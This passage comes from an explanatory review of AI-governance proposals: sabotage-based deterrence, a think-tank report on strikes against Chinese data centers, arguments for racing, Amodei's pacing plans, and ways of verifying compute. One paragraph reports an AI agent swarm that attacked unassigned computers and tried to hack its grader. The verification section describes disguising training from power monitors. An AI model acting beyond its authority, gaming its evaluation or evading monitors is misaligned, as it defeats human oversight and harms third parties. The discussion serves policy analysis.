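5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that physical strikes are probably unnecessary, because a state could do enough damage at the lower steps of escalation. It recommends that governments improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, so that they have less reason to use missiles.

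Covert sabotage, one step on MAIM's escalation ladder, can delay a rival's project, but it deters the rival only if the rival suspects who was responsible or already knows that the other state is willing to sabotage its projects. If the sabotage works perfectly, the victim blames a software fault, learns nothing about the other state's resolve and starts again. The highest step on the ladder gives a state some way to respond to a project that is too well protected to attack directly. At that step, MAIM becomes ordinary deterrence between nuclear powers and carries the same dangers.

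### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to explain its escalation ladder in advance. A government that discovers an intruder in its largest data center must be able to tell a limited attempt to stop a training run from the start of a general war. It must also know beforehand that its rival is willing to act, or the threat won't deter it. Deterrence assumes that leaders are rational and want to survive, so Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep large numbers of AI chips away from terrorists and rogue states.

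"Superintelligence Strategy" suggests building large data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people, much as the superpowers put many of their missile silos in thinly populated country. Companies have not chosen sites with this in mind. Some have gone to small places like Abilene and New Carlisle for land and electricity, but Colossus 2 is in Memphis, and one of the world's greatest concentrations of data centers is in Northern Virginia, on the edge of Washington. Moving them would be expensive, and companies would presumably be reluctant to pay for a move that made it less risky for a foreign government to bomb their property.

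The logic of MAIM is also a reason not to harden sites with bunkers and other defences. If one country could make its clusters safe from attack, it could bid for dominance without fear, and its rival might attack before the bunkers were finished. The same reasoning led the superpowers to limit missile defences. But a government would find it hard to deliberately leave some of its most valuable industrial sites open to attack. Doing so also conflicts with ordinary security, since defences that keep out a rival's saboteurs also keep out thieves who want to steal the model.

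Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two researchers at the policy research organisation RAND, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War to Hendrycks and colleagues. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they propose to discourage AI-fuelled conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. They also want to avoid disrupting American technological progress, which MAIM would deliberately put at risk. Vulnerable cities and weapons that could survive an attack both helped stabilise the Cold War. MAIM treats clusters like the cities, which had to stay exposed, while a strategy of resilience treats AI more like the weapons, which were safest when nobody could hope to destroy them in one blow. The nuclear analogy can't settle which is right, because a frontier cluster is partly a valuable civilian asset and partly, if superintelligence is as powerful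 as these writers fear, a weapon.

Frelinger and Mueller also say that states race all-out because they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If resilience made governments less afraid of coming second, it could weaken the motive for sabotage as well as the means. Resilience would do little about a system that escaped its owner's control, which is one of the two reasons Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be able to stop one another.

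The last stabilising measure is transparency. A government that can't tell whether a cluster is serving customers or training something dangerous might attack the wrong site. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, since the owner of a harmless data center would want to prove it. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. More speculatively, they suggest that AI inspectors could examine the code on the spot and report only whether the site was following the rules, without passing on commercial or military secrets. Under the MIRI agreement, by contrast, the technical staff tell both governments everything they learn.

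By this stage, both proposals would put inspectors in data centers, monitor chips closely, and allow attacks on a dangerous project as a last resort. But the MIRI agreement sets its limits in FLOP, starting at 10^22, so that everyone knows what it forbids. MAIM uses a less exact standard, with each state judging for itself whether a project is "destabilising". This avoids negotiating over numbers that better algorithms would soon make obsolete, but it leaves companies and governments unsure how far they can go before someone attacks.

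Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to be temporary. They hope it will give states time to agree on a slow, jointly supervised move towards superintelligence, in which they tolerate little risk and share the benefits. MIRI's plan ends in a similar place.

### Why not a moratorium, or a Manhattan Project?

The paper rejects a voluntary moratorium, including one that would begin only when tests showed a model had some dangerous ability, such as expert hacking. Armed forces want these abilities, so a test result that alarmed safety researchers might make a general more eager to continue. The paper argues that even a signed treaty would be ineffective without a way to check compliance, because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and carry on itself. It also argues that states will break any treaty that has no threat of force behind it.

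This is a strong objection to a pause that relies on goodwill, like the one in the March 2023 open letter. It is much weaker against the MIRI agreement, which came out eight months after the paper and includes inspections and the threat of force. Only the point about motives still applies, because a government that badly wants the military benefits of advanced AI will be reluctant to sign a strict agreement and will look for ways around it afterwards. The same government might also resist a standoff that keeps it from those benefits, but MAIM doesn't need its consent.

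Hendrycks and colleagues are equally critical of an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme of that kind to reach AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues picture a government compound in the desert, full of AI chips and top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals because so many of the field's best people are. China could see the compound from space. Its leaders would understand that the United States was seeking a permanent advantage over them, possibly at the risk of killing everyone, and Hendrycks and colleagues see no reason to expect China to do nothing.

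Soviet spies knew about the Manhattan Project before the first atomic test, but the Soviet Union was fighting Germany, was allied with the United States and had no practical way to stop the work. A rival today has many more ways to stop a similar AI project. The objection also applies to private companies. If one were about to build superintelligence, China would have much the same reason to fear it. The warning about a desert compound could therefore apply to a very large commercial site, although a company selling chatbots has a more plausible innocent explanation for building one.

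Barnett and Scher's research agenda compares four scenarios, one of which, "Threat of Sabotage", is much like this. Governments worry that AI will upset the balance of power and threaten to interfere with one another's projects. They may carry out the sabotage, but the threat alone might be enough to keep progress slow. Barnett and Scher see slower AI development and the limited need for cooperation between rivals as advantages. Their main concerns are whether the standoff would be stable and whether it would escalate. They rate the risks of war and of losing control as higher here than under a halt, so MAIM looks like a fallback if no agreement is possible. They also suggest it could lead to an agreement, since states tired of the danger might prefer inspections to threats.

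### Stokes's plan for a Chinese breakthrough

In September 2026 several news sites reported that an American think tank wanted to bomb Chinese data centers. The source was *Superpowers and AGI*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington had published on 27 August. Its author, Jacob Stokes, was a national security official in the Obama administration. His CNAS staff page lists him as a senior fellow and deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program.

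Most of Stokes's report is about how AGI would change the rivalry between the United States and China, rather than about bombing. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and doesn't predict whether or when it will arrive. He thinks AGI wouldn't automatically make either country dominant, because a state would have to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence at a reasonable cost, which might not always work. He also doubts that China is single-mindedly racing for AGI. He finds a "messy" mixture of aims there, in which AGI is becoming more important but doesn't guide the whole field as it does in Silicon Valley.

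Two of the report's nine recommendations deal directly with a Chinese AGI project. One is to run an exercise in which officials consider what might lead Washington to block such a project and how it might do so. The other is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The rest include diplomatic channels with China on AI, better tracking of the inputs to AGI, limits on American help to China's AI industry and programmes to cushion the effects on society.

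According to the South China Morning Post, Stokes wants the US government to study whether diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures could keep China from reaching AGI first. American models are some months ahead, so he considers a scenario in which a "surprise technological breakthrough" brings China close to AGI, or all the way there, before the United States. He thinks Washington should then consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centers used to train and run the system. These could come before or after China reached AGI.

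Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, as quoted in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* on the French site Developpez.com. He writes that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. At an online event on 3 September, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. So he recommends preparing for a decision to strike, and he would want officials to weigh the risk of a general war first. He doesn't recommend striking China now or say that Chinese progress towards AGI would by itself justify an attack.

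*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a report that says a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States. But the report's phases cover both countries, including a phase in which either one has AGI and the other doesn't, so the passage would describe China's options just as well if the United States were ahead.

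Stokes argues that stealing the technology would be legally and morally justified because of China's alleged record of stealing American intellectual property. But he admits that American intelligence agencies have not been organised to gather technological secrets for decades, which is presumably why he wants them to start preparing early.

### How the headlines compare

The headlines range from roughly fair to wrong. Wilkins's headline, which says it is "time to consider" strikes, is close to what Stokes wrote but omits the Chinese breakthrough that would have to come first. The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presents a contingency as an instruction and attributes it to Stokes. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, calls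 the strikes a "recommendation". In an announcement on 2 September, CNAS (2026) instead described the report as a study of how the competition might play out and the risks both sides would face.

Chinese readers also got a harsh version from the site Guancha (观察者网), whose headline, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), says that a US think tank has actually proposed attacking Chinese data centers and calls this "reckless in the extreme". The quoted phrase closely matches the words of an American critic, William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, who told the South China Morning Post that such strikes would be "the height of recklessness". The article opens more carefully, saying that the report openly discusses strikes, but it still accuses the think tank of using a hypothetical technology as a reason to attack China's civilian infrastructure and of pushing technological competition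 towards a hot war.

The exaggeration matters, but correcting it might not reassure Beijing. Even in the accurate version, a former American official asks the Pentagon to prepare for possible attacks on Chinese data centers, perhaps before China has built anything dangerous. However, a think tank's report isn't government policy, and governments make contingency plans for many wars they hope never to fight.

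### Mutual restraint and one-sided denial

MAIM and Stokes's plan could involve the same attack on the same data center, but they are different policies. Under MAIM, the United States and China would each give up its bid for dominance because the other could sabotage it, so the restraint lasts only while both remain vulnerable. Stokes considers how the United States might deny AGI to China while remaining free to build it. That works best if the United States can sabotage China's data centers and China can't sabotage America's, which is the kind of imbalance MAIM is meant to avoid.

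Denial has more in common with preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines whether AGI could tempt states into war for this reason, either to secure its advantages or to keep them from rivals. MAIM depends on that temptation, because a government that would never attack a rival's project can't credibly threaten to do so. MAIM is a form of mutual restraint because the threatening state also accepts limits on itself.

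Chinese officials would find it hard to tell an American policy of denial from one of mutual restraint. They might learn that the United States was preparing to attack their data centers, but they couldn't infer its intentions from that, so they would have to look at what American companies were doing with their own clusters. If those companies were still racing towards superintelligence, then by MAIM's reasoning China should sabotage their projects. An American policy of denial could therefore provoke the attack on American projects that mutual restraint is supposed to make unnecessary.

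Stokes's scepticism also makes strikes harder to justify. If AGI would give China an advantage only slowly and uncertainly, the United States would have time to catch up, steal the technology or adapt, and would have less reason to risk a nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues have more reason to support drastic action because they are concerned with superintelligence, which they think could decide whether other states survive. Stokes does list new military capabilities and a large-scale loss of control among the ways AGI might affect the balance of power, so he might consider the danger comparable in some cases. A scenario exercise could help officials identify those cases.

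Both policies depend on recognising when to act. Stokes warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither sudden nor visible, in which case the phases he describes would overlap. A president who asked whether China was on the verge of AGI might get different answers from different agencies, and possibly none of them would know. MAIM has the same problem with automated AI research, which could grow gradually out of ordinary work at an AI company. But a mistake is more dangerous under a policy of denial, because it may start a war over a project that would never have succeeded, while a country that had accepted mutual restraint could ask for an inspection first.

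## The case for staying ahead of China rather than stopping

A worldwide halt and a standoff based on sabotage would both require the United States to accept limits on its own AI projects. Many people in Washington and the AI industry think that would be a mistake as long as China might carry on. Some want to win as fast as possible and think any American restraint would help China. Others want to slow down, but by no more than the American lead allows. Both groups accept a premise that Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, stated to a Senate committee: "The country that leads in AI will shape the 21st-century global order."

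### Winning the race

The most ambitious official proposal for staying ahead of China came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Its recommendation was closer to industrial policy than to the government compound in the desert pictured by Hendrycks and colleagues, who oppose the idea. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Defense Department would give the project its highest priority rating, so suppliers would have to fill the project's orders first. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that the countries first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance of power. He also named energy as a bottleneck and suggested faster permits for data centers.

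Helberg said that China was also racing towards AGI. Stokes, in his CNAS report, found that China's aims were much more mixed. If Stokes is right, an American crash programme could start the race its supporters want to win. Those supporters could answer that power stations and data centres take years to build, so a country that waited for proof of a Chinese project would begin too late.

The Trump administration reasons much as the commission does. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 states that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese-run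 AI.

The heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, and the White House responded with a voluntary accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had been posting that week about the importance of winning.

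The argument for staying ahead is that AI brings wealth and military power, that the leader gets to write the rules, and that Beijing either won't slow down or can't be trusted to. On this view, China gains whatever the United States gives up. The argument's weakness is that a lead used entirely for speed does nothing to prevent loss of control. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, reaching it six months before China only changes where the disaster starts.

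Someone who favours racing can answer this in two ways. The first answer is that the danger is exaggerated. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, takes roughly this line. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which set off the September debate, was "orchestrated". The second answer is that American companies will be more careful than Chinese ones. That may be true, but being careful takes time, so this answer works only if the Americans use some of their lead to slow down.

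The case for racing depends heavily on how much racing would raise the risk of human extinction. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that racing made the United States 30 percentage points more likely to reach superintelligence first and made extinction 5 points more likely. Racing would then make sense only if a Chinese victory were at least a sixth as bad as extinction. If racing added only a tenth of a point to the chance of extinction, a Chinese victory would need to be only one three-hundredth as bad. Two people with the same view of the Chinese government could therefore disagree about whether to race because they estimate the extinction risk differently.

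The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is a bad choice even for a country that cares only about itself. They think it would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe, partly by making nuclear war more likely and leaving safety researchers too little time. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. They argue that international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits people hope to get from racing, at much lower risk.

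The argument depends mostly on its last step. Supporters of racing mostly claim that no reliable agreement with China is available, not that racing would be better than one. A paper on self-interest can't settle whether such an agreement is available, but its argument still gives a country a reason to try for one before racing, because a failed negotiation does far less harm than an unnecessary race.

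The doubt about domination is harder for supporters of the race view to answer. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to "lead in AI". A country might be ahead on some abilities and behind on others, by a little or a lot, for a month or a decade. Factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter in war, and a slightly better model doesn't replace them. Bauschard sees little reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI so powerful that none of these things mattered. This is a problem for anyone who says both that AI will overwhelm every other source of power and that the country that builds it first will be safe.

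### Using a lead to slow down

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals could give up part of its lead to get safety right. Dario Amodei has since turned this idea into a detailed plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly.

One was that AI had been improving far faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading its work. The incident did little economic damage. Amodei worried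 that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet by hijacking other people's computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The estimate is his own, but the incident is evidence that AI agents can act together towards ends their developers never chose.

Amodei also said he had not supported the six-month pause requested in the 2023 open letter because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He thought studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

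His plan had three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with much the same access as employees, to check that it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for anyone else. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check that those governments were complying.

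This is much less than a halt, because companies would keep training larger models as long as they took enough time to make them safe and outsiders confirmed it.

### The proposed law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles:

1. A company would assess the risks each time it started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
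2. Government agencies, or outside testers licensed by them, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or a model's internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators like those at Anthropic.
4. When a company had a significantly more capable model, it would wait before using it to improve later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could make it much longer.
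5. An agency would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The wait limits what Amodei calls recursive self-improvement and Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion". Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years for small jobs such as writing code to filter data. In the extreme case, a model would build its successor, which would build another, with no human involved or able to understand what was happening. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it. A waiting period still allows automated research, but it gives people some time to examine a new model before it starts to shape the next one.

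The power to block training may matter more than the wait. Parekh (2026) observes in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. An agency with that power could in practice stop the largest runs altogether. But Amodei would allow large runs by default, unless an agency stepped in, whereas MIRI's agreement would forbid them until researchers know how to make a superintelligence safe.

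Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His belief about safety is his main disagreement with Scher and colleagues, because neither the benefits nor a lead over China would be worth much if the technology killed everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it. That criticism seems fair, though MIRI's researchers don't fully defend the opposite claim either.

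Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators, and agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, disagrees with Amodei about how to set the pace. In September Amodei had considered two methods: capping the computing power that companies use for research on making AI more capable, or blocking models that pass an ability threshold without matching safety measures. He now prefers the thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer. Lifland prefers the cap because officials can count chips, while the science of measuring AI risk is still so poor that every decision to block a model would be open to dispute. An agency might also find it hard to tell a multibillion-dollar company to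 stop on the basis of a contested test result.

In the first essay, Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These model results are uncertain, and they generously assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. To gain a year or two, regulators would need to lengthen the wait considerably or use their blocking power often.

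### China and the chip controls

Amodei told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", which Shultz (2026) notes disapprovingly in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. In Part 2 he asks the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", which restrict sales of advanced chips. He praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

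Amodei disagrees with people who say that any precaution would hand the race to China. By Mowshowitz's summary, he argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei backs three bills on chips (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). Chip controls make the rest of his plan practical, because if Chinese companies can't get enough chips, American companies can take longer over each model without falling behind.

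His company, Anthropic, had already made the case for American export controls in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*. The paper describes computing power as the most important ingredient of frontier AI and attributes the democracies' large advantage in it to their own innovation and to those controls. On this view, the main task for the United States and its allies is to keep that advantage.

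Critics doubt that Washington can hold China back and win its cooperation at the same time. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser says it is unrealistic to expect Chinese officials to negotiate after Amodei's September essay called China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser also cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but concedes that the study didn't test political leaders.

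Amodei could reply that an out-of-control superintelligence would threaten China too, so its leaders have their own reasons to cooperate, however he describes them. Governments have also made arms agreements with enemies they described in much worse terms. The objection about second place is harder to answer, because relaxing export controls is a natural offer in exchange for Chinese restraint, and a promise to keep them in place appears to rule that out.

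### How far a lead can stretch

A country that uses three months of its lead on caution can't use them again later, when the models may be more dangerous. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, far more than a lead measured in months allows, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. MIRI's drafters guessed in 2025 that China would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped. If that is still about right, delaying American progress by three and a half to five months would use up most of the lead.

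Lifland would start by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then negotiate hard for an international slowdown. He would have American companies resume only if that failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless. The companies would then go as slowly as they could without losing the race, while the government tried to slow China down. The plan borrows from both sides of the dispute, accepting that the United States may have to stay ahead but treating that as a fallback.

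In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is computing power, about nine times as much as China has, rather than a fixed lead in months. As AI takes over more of AI research, a country with more chips can run more artificial researchers and more experiments at once. It can also run more AI workers in its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. The United States could therefore make up later the time it gives up to caution today, and pacing might slow it little or not at all overall.

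If this is right, a lead can be used more than once. But Parrack's argument has weak points, several of which he discusses himself. China might pool its chips in one project while American companies kept competing with one another. If four American companies shared the nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only a little over twice as much computing power as a united Chinese project. The advantage would also shrink if the export controls failed.

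Another problem is that the United States would recover the lost time by using AI to do AI research very fast, which is what the waiting period is meant to slow. If it were careful for a year and then caught up in a burst of automated research, it might have been careful at the wrong time. The computing advantage helps most if researchers use the slower period to solve the safety problems that would otherwise make the burst dangerous, and a year or two may not be enough.

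### Support, and the charge of regulatory capture

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the September essay within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed its general direction. The companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. Part 2 came out on the same day as an essay by Altman and Greg Brockman, who called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people and for companies to prove their safeguards before going further. Parekh points out that Altman and Brockman, unlike Amodei, name no government role or means of enforcement.

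Eleven weeks after the first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. An earlier essay by Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Part 2 had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

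Sacks called Part 2 obvious "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage. He had made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025. In his view, assessments, audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a giant company with a single family of models can absorb. He said they would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses are now adopting.

Fixed costs do burden small companies more. An audit that costs ten million dollars hardly matters to Anthropic but could bankrupt a start-up. However, Amodei's principles apply to frontier models, and a company that adapts a small model to answer customers' emails isn't training one. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if lawmakers extended the rules to small models. There is some reason to fear they might, since VandeHei and Allen note that some safety advocates worry about small models, especially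 ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects instead to letting AI companies design the regulation. He wants more regulation and agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A company in that position might well like rules that preserved its lead. The chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

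The details of the plan don't fit this explanation well. A waiting period most hurts the company with the strongest new model, which in late 2026 was often Anthropic. The government would gain the power to block Anthropic's own training runs, and Amodei wants to leave states free to pass stricter laws and to keep AI companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness. A firm that only wanted to keep out competitors would more likely ask for a weak federal law that overrode state laws. Still, Anthropic could profit from good rules or bad ones, so its motives aren't evidence of whether these rules are good. A sensible response to the charge is to have officials with no stake in the company write the thresholds and choose the evaluators.

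A different worry about Anthropic's incentives concerns what Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which he hopes Anthropic can lead the market with safer products and make other companies copy its precautions. He admits that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the harm from that speed outweighs the benefit if even the best current precautions are far from adequate, because rivals copy the speed along with the safety measures.

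### The employees' letter

The word "pacing" came from employees of AI companies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't ask their employers to stop. The tools, like Barnett and Scher's "Off Switch", would give governments a choice they don't yet have.

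The letter appeals to people who disagree about the danger, since someone who expects automated research to go well might still want tools to slow it down. For the same reason, it commits nobody to using them. Companies could cite the effort as proof of responsibility while continuing to automate their research, and the dangerous models might exist before the tools are ready. Supporters can reply that a promise to slow down means little until other governments can check it, so someone has to build the means of checking first.

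The signatories also have mixed interests. Many AI company employees own shares whose value depends on rapid progress, so asking for a slowdown could cost them money, though asking for research into how to slow down costs them little for now. Some employees have since gone further. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting from November that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

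The letter also assumes that slowing down has to be an international effort. *America First*, a newsletter post responding to the debate, questions this. It describes the United States as the only country that can produce a frontier model, and points out that the case for global coordination rests on the fear that China would otherwise overtake the United States. If China couldn't, the United States could slow down without a treaty.

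## Can a shutdown be verified, and would it stop AI progress?

If slowing down takes an international agreement, each government needs a way to check that the others are keeping to it. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) divides verification into two parts familiar to arms-control inspectors. "Completeness" means that a country has declared everything it should have, and "correctness" means that it uses what it declared as it promised. For AI chips, completeness is much harder to verify. Even perfect inspections would leave a further problem, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability.

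### Finding the chips that already exist

Under the MIRI agreement, intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would search for existing chips, using sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data, informers and inspections. Much of this work is record-keeping, and outsiders have already done a good deal of it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

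Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster of that size would still be powerful, since a million H100s running together at 50% utilisation could repeat Grok 4's training in 12 days. The limit may also be too low, because the world's stock of chips has more than doubled since the end of 2025 and the estimate assumes that companies with known purchases still hold what they bought. A government that meant to cheat could take chips from a company that had bought them openly.

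Scher and colleagues argue that this step is still needed even though new chips will soon outnumber the old ones, which some people see as a reason to skip it. They say the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which doesn't shrink when someone builds more elsewhere. They also don't think voluntary declarations are enough, because Beijing and Washington would each assume the other was hiding chips.

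### Counting new chips

New chips are the easiest part of the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is narrow enough that inspectors could track every chip from the factory to a registered data center today, and governments could halt production in the worst case.

The method needs little new technology, but inspectors would need extensive access. China would have to admit foreign inspectors to the plants that make Huawei's chips, and TSMC would have to admit inspectors from a body in which China held half the decision-making power.

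Thieves might still steal chips in transit, and this risk becomes more serious as the number of chips needed for a dangerous project falls. A secret chip factory is a more distant worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build one today that produced frontier AI chips. One might be feasible if cruder chips became good enough, but it would be bigger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

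If the tracking works, no new chips reach hidden sites, and governments have to search for hidden clusters only once, when the agreement begins. An early start would make that search smaller, because at the present growth rate of about 2.6-fold a year, each year of delay adds more chips to it than companies had sold in all previous years.

### Checking what a declared cluster is doing

Once a cluster is on the register, inspectors have to tell permitted inference from forbidden training without trusting the owner. At first, this would require people in the building with physical access to the chips. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think better methods could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Governments would need to install special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centers and build at least one data center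 that both sides trusted to analyse sensitive records without leaking them.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips log their activity so that inspectors could check it afterwards. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the jobs an owner had declared and check that the results matched. To catch undeclared jobs, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves the cluster. The inspectors would store a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and the owner would later have to show that the declared jobs accounted for all the traffic. An earlier version of the paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), estimates that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device, so the system was still a design in the spring of 2026.

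A simpler instrument is a power meter that the owner doesn't control, installed on the building's supply cable. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Inference has no such steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, borrowed a method from sonar that tracks a rhythm even as it drifts. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate.

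They also tried eight ways of disguising the training. Only one worked, hiding up to 73% of five-minute readings, but over a whole day the meter still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, an operator using this disguise needed roughly two to four times as much computation to get an equally good model. These results are promising, but all the power readings came from a simulation, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would cause false alarms.

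A meter also can't show what the chips are training. MIRI's agreement lets companies keep adapting old models, so inspectors would still have to tell legal training from illegal training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expresses doubt that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the share of chips doing inference, would be enough. The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less useful, because much of the training of recent models consists of having the model attempt problems, which is inference, and then reinforcing the successful attempts.

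Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless think governments could control declared clusters today, because inspectors can have a cluster switched off if they can't tell what it is doing. On this view, better monitoring technology would mainly let more data centers stay open during a halt. The success of the halt depends more on undeclared clusters.

### Looking for hidden sites

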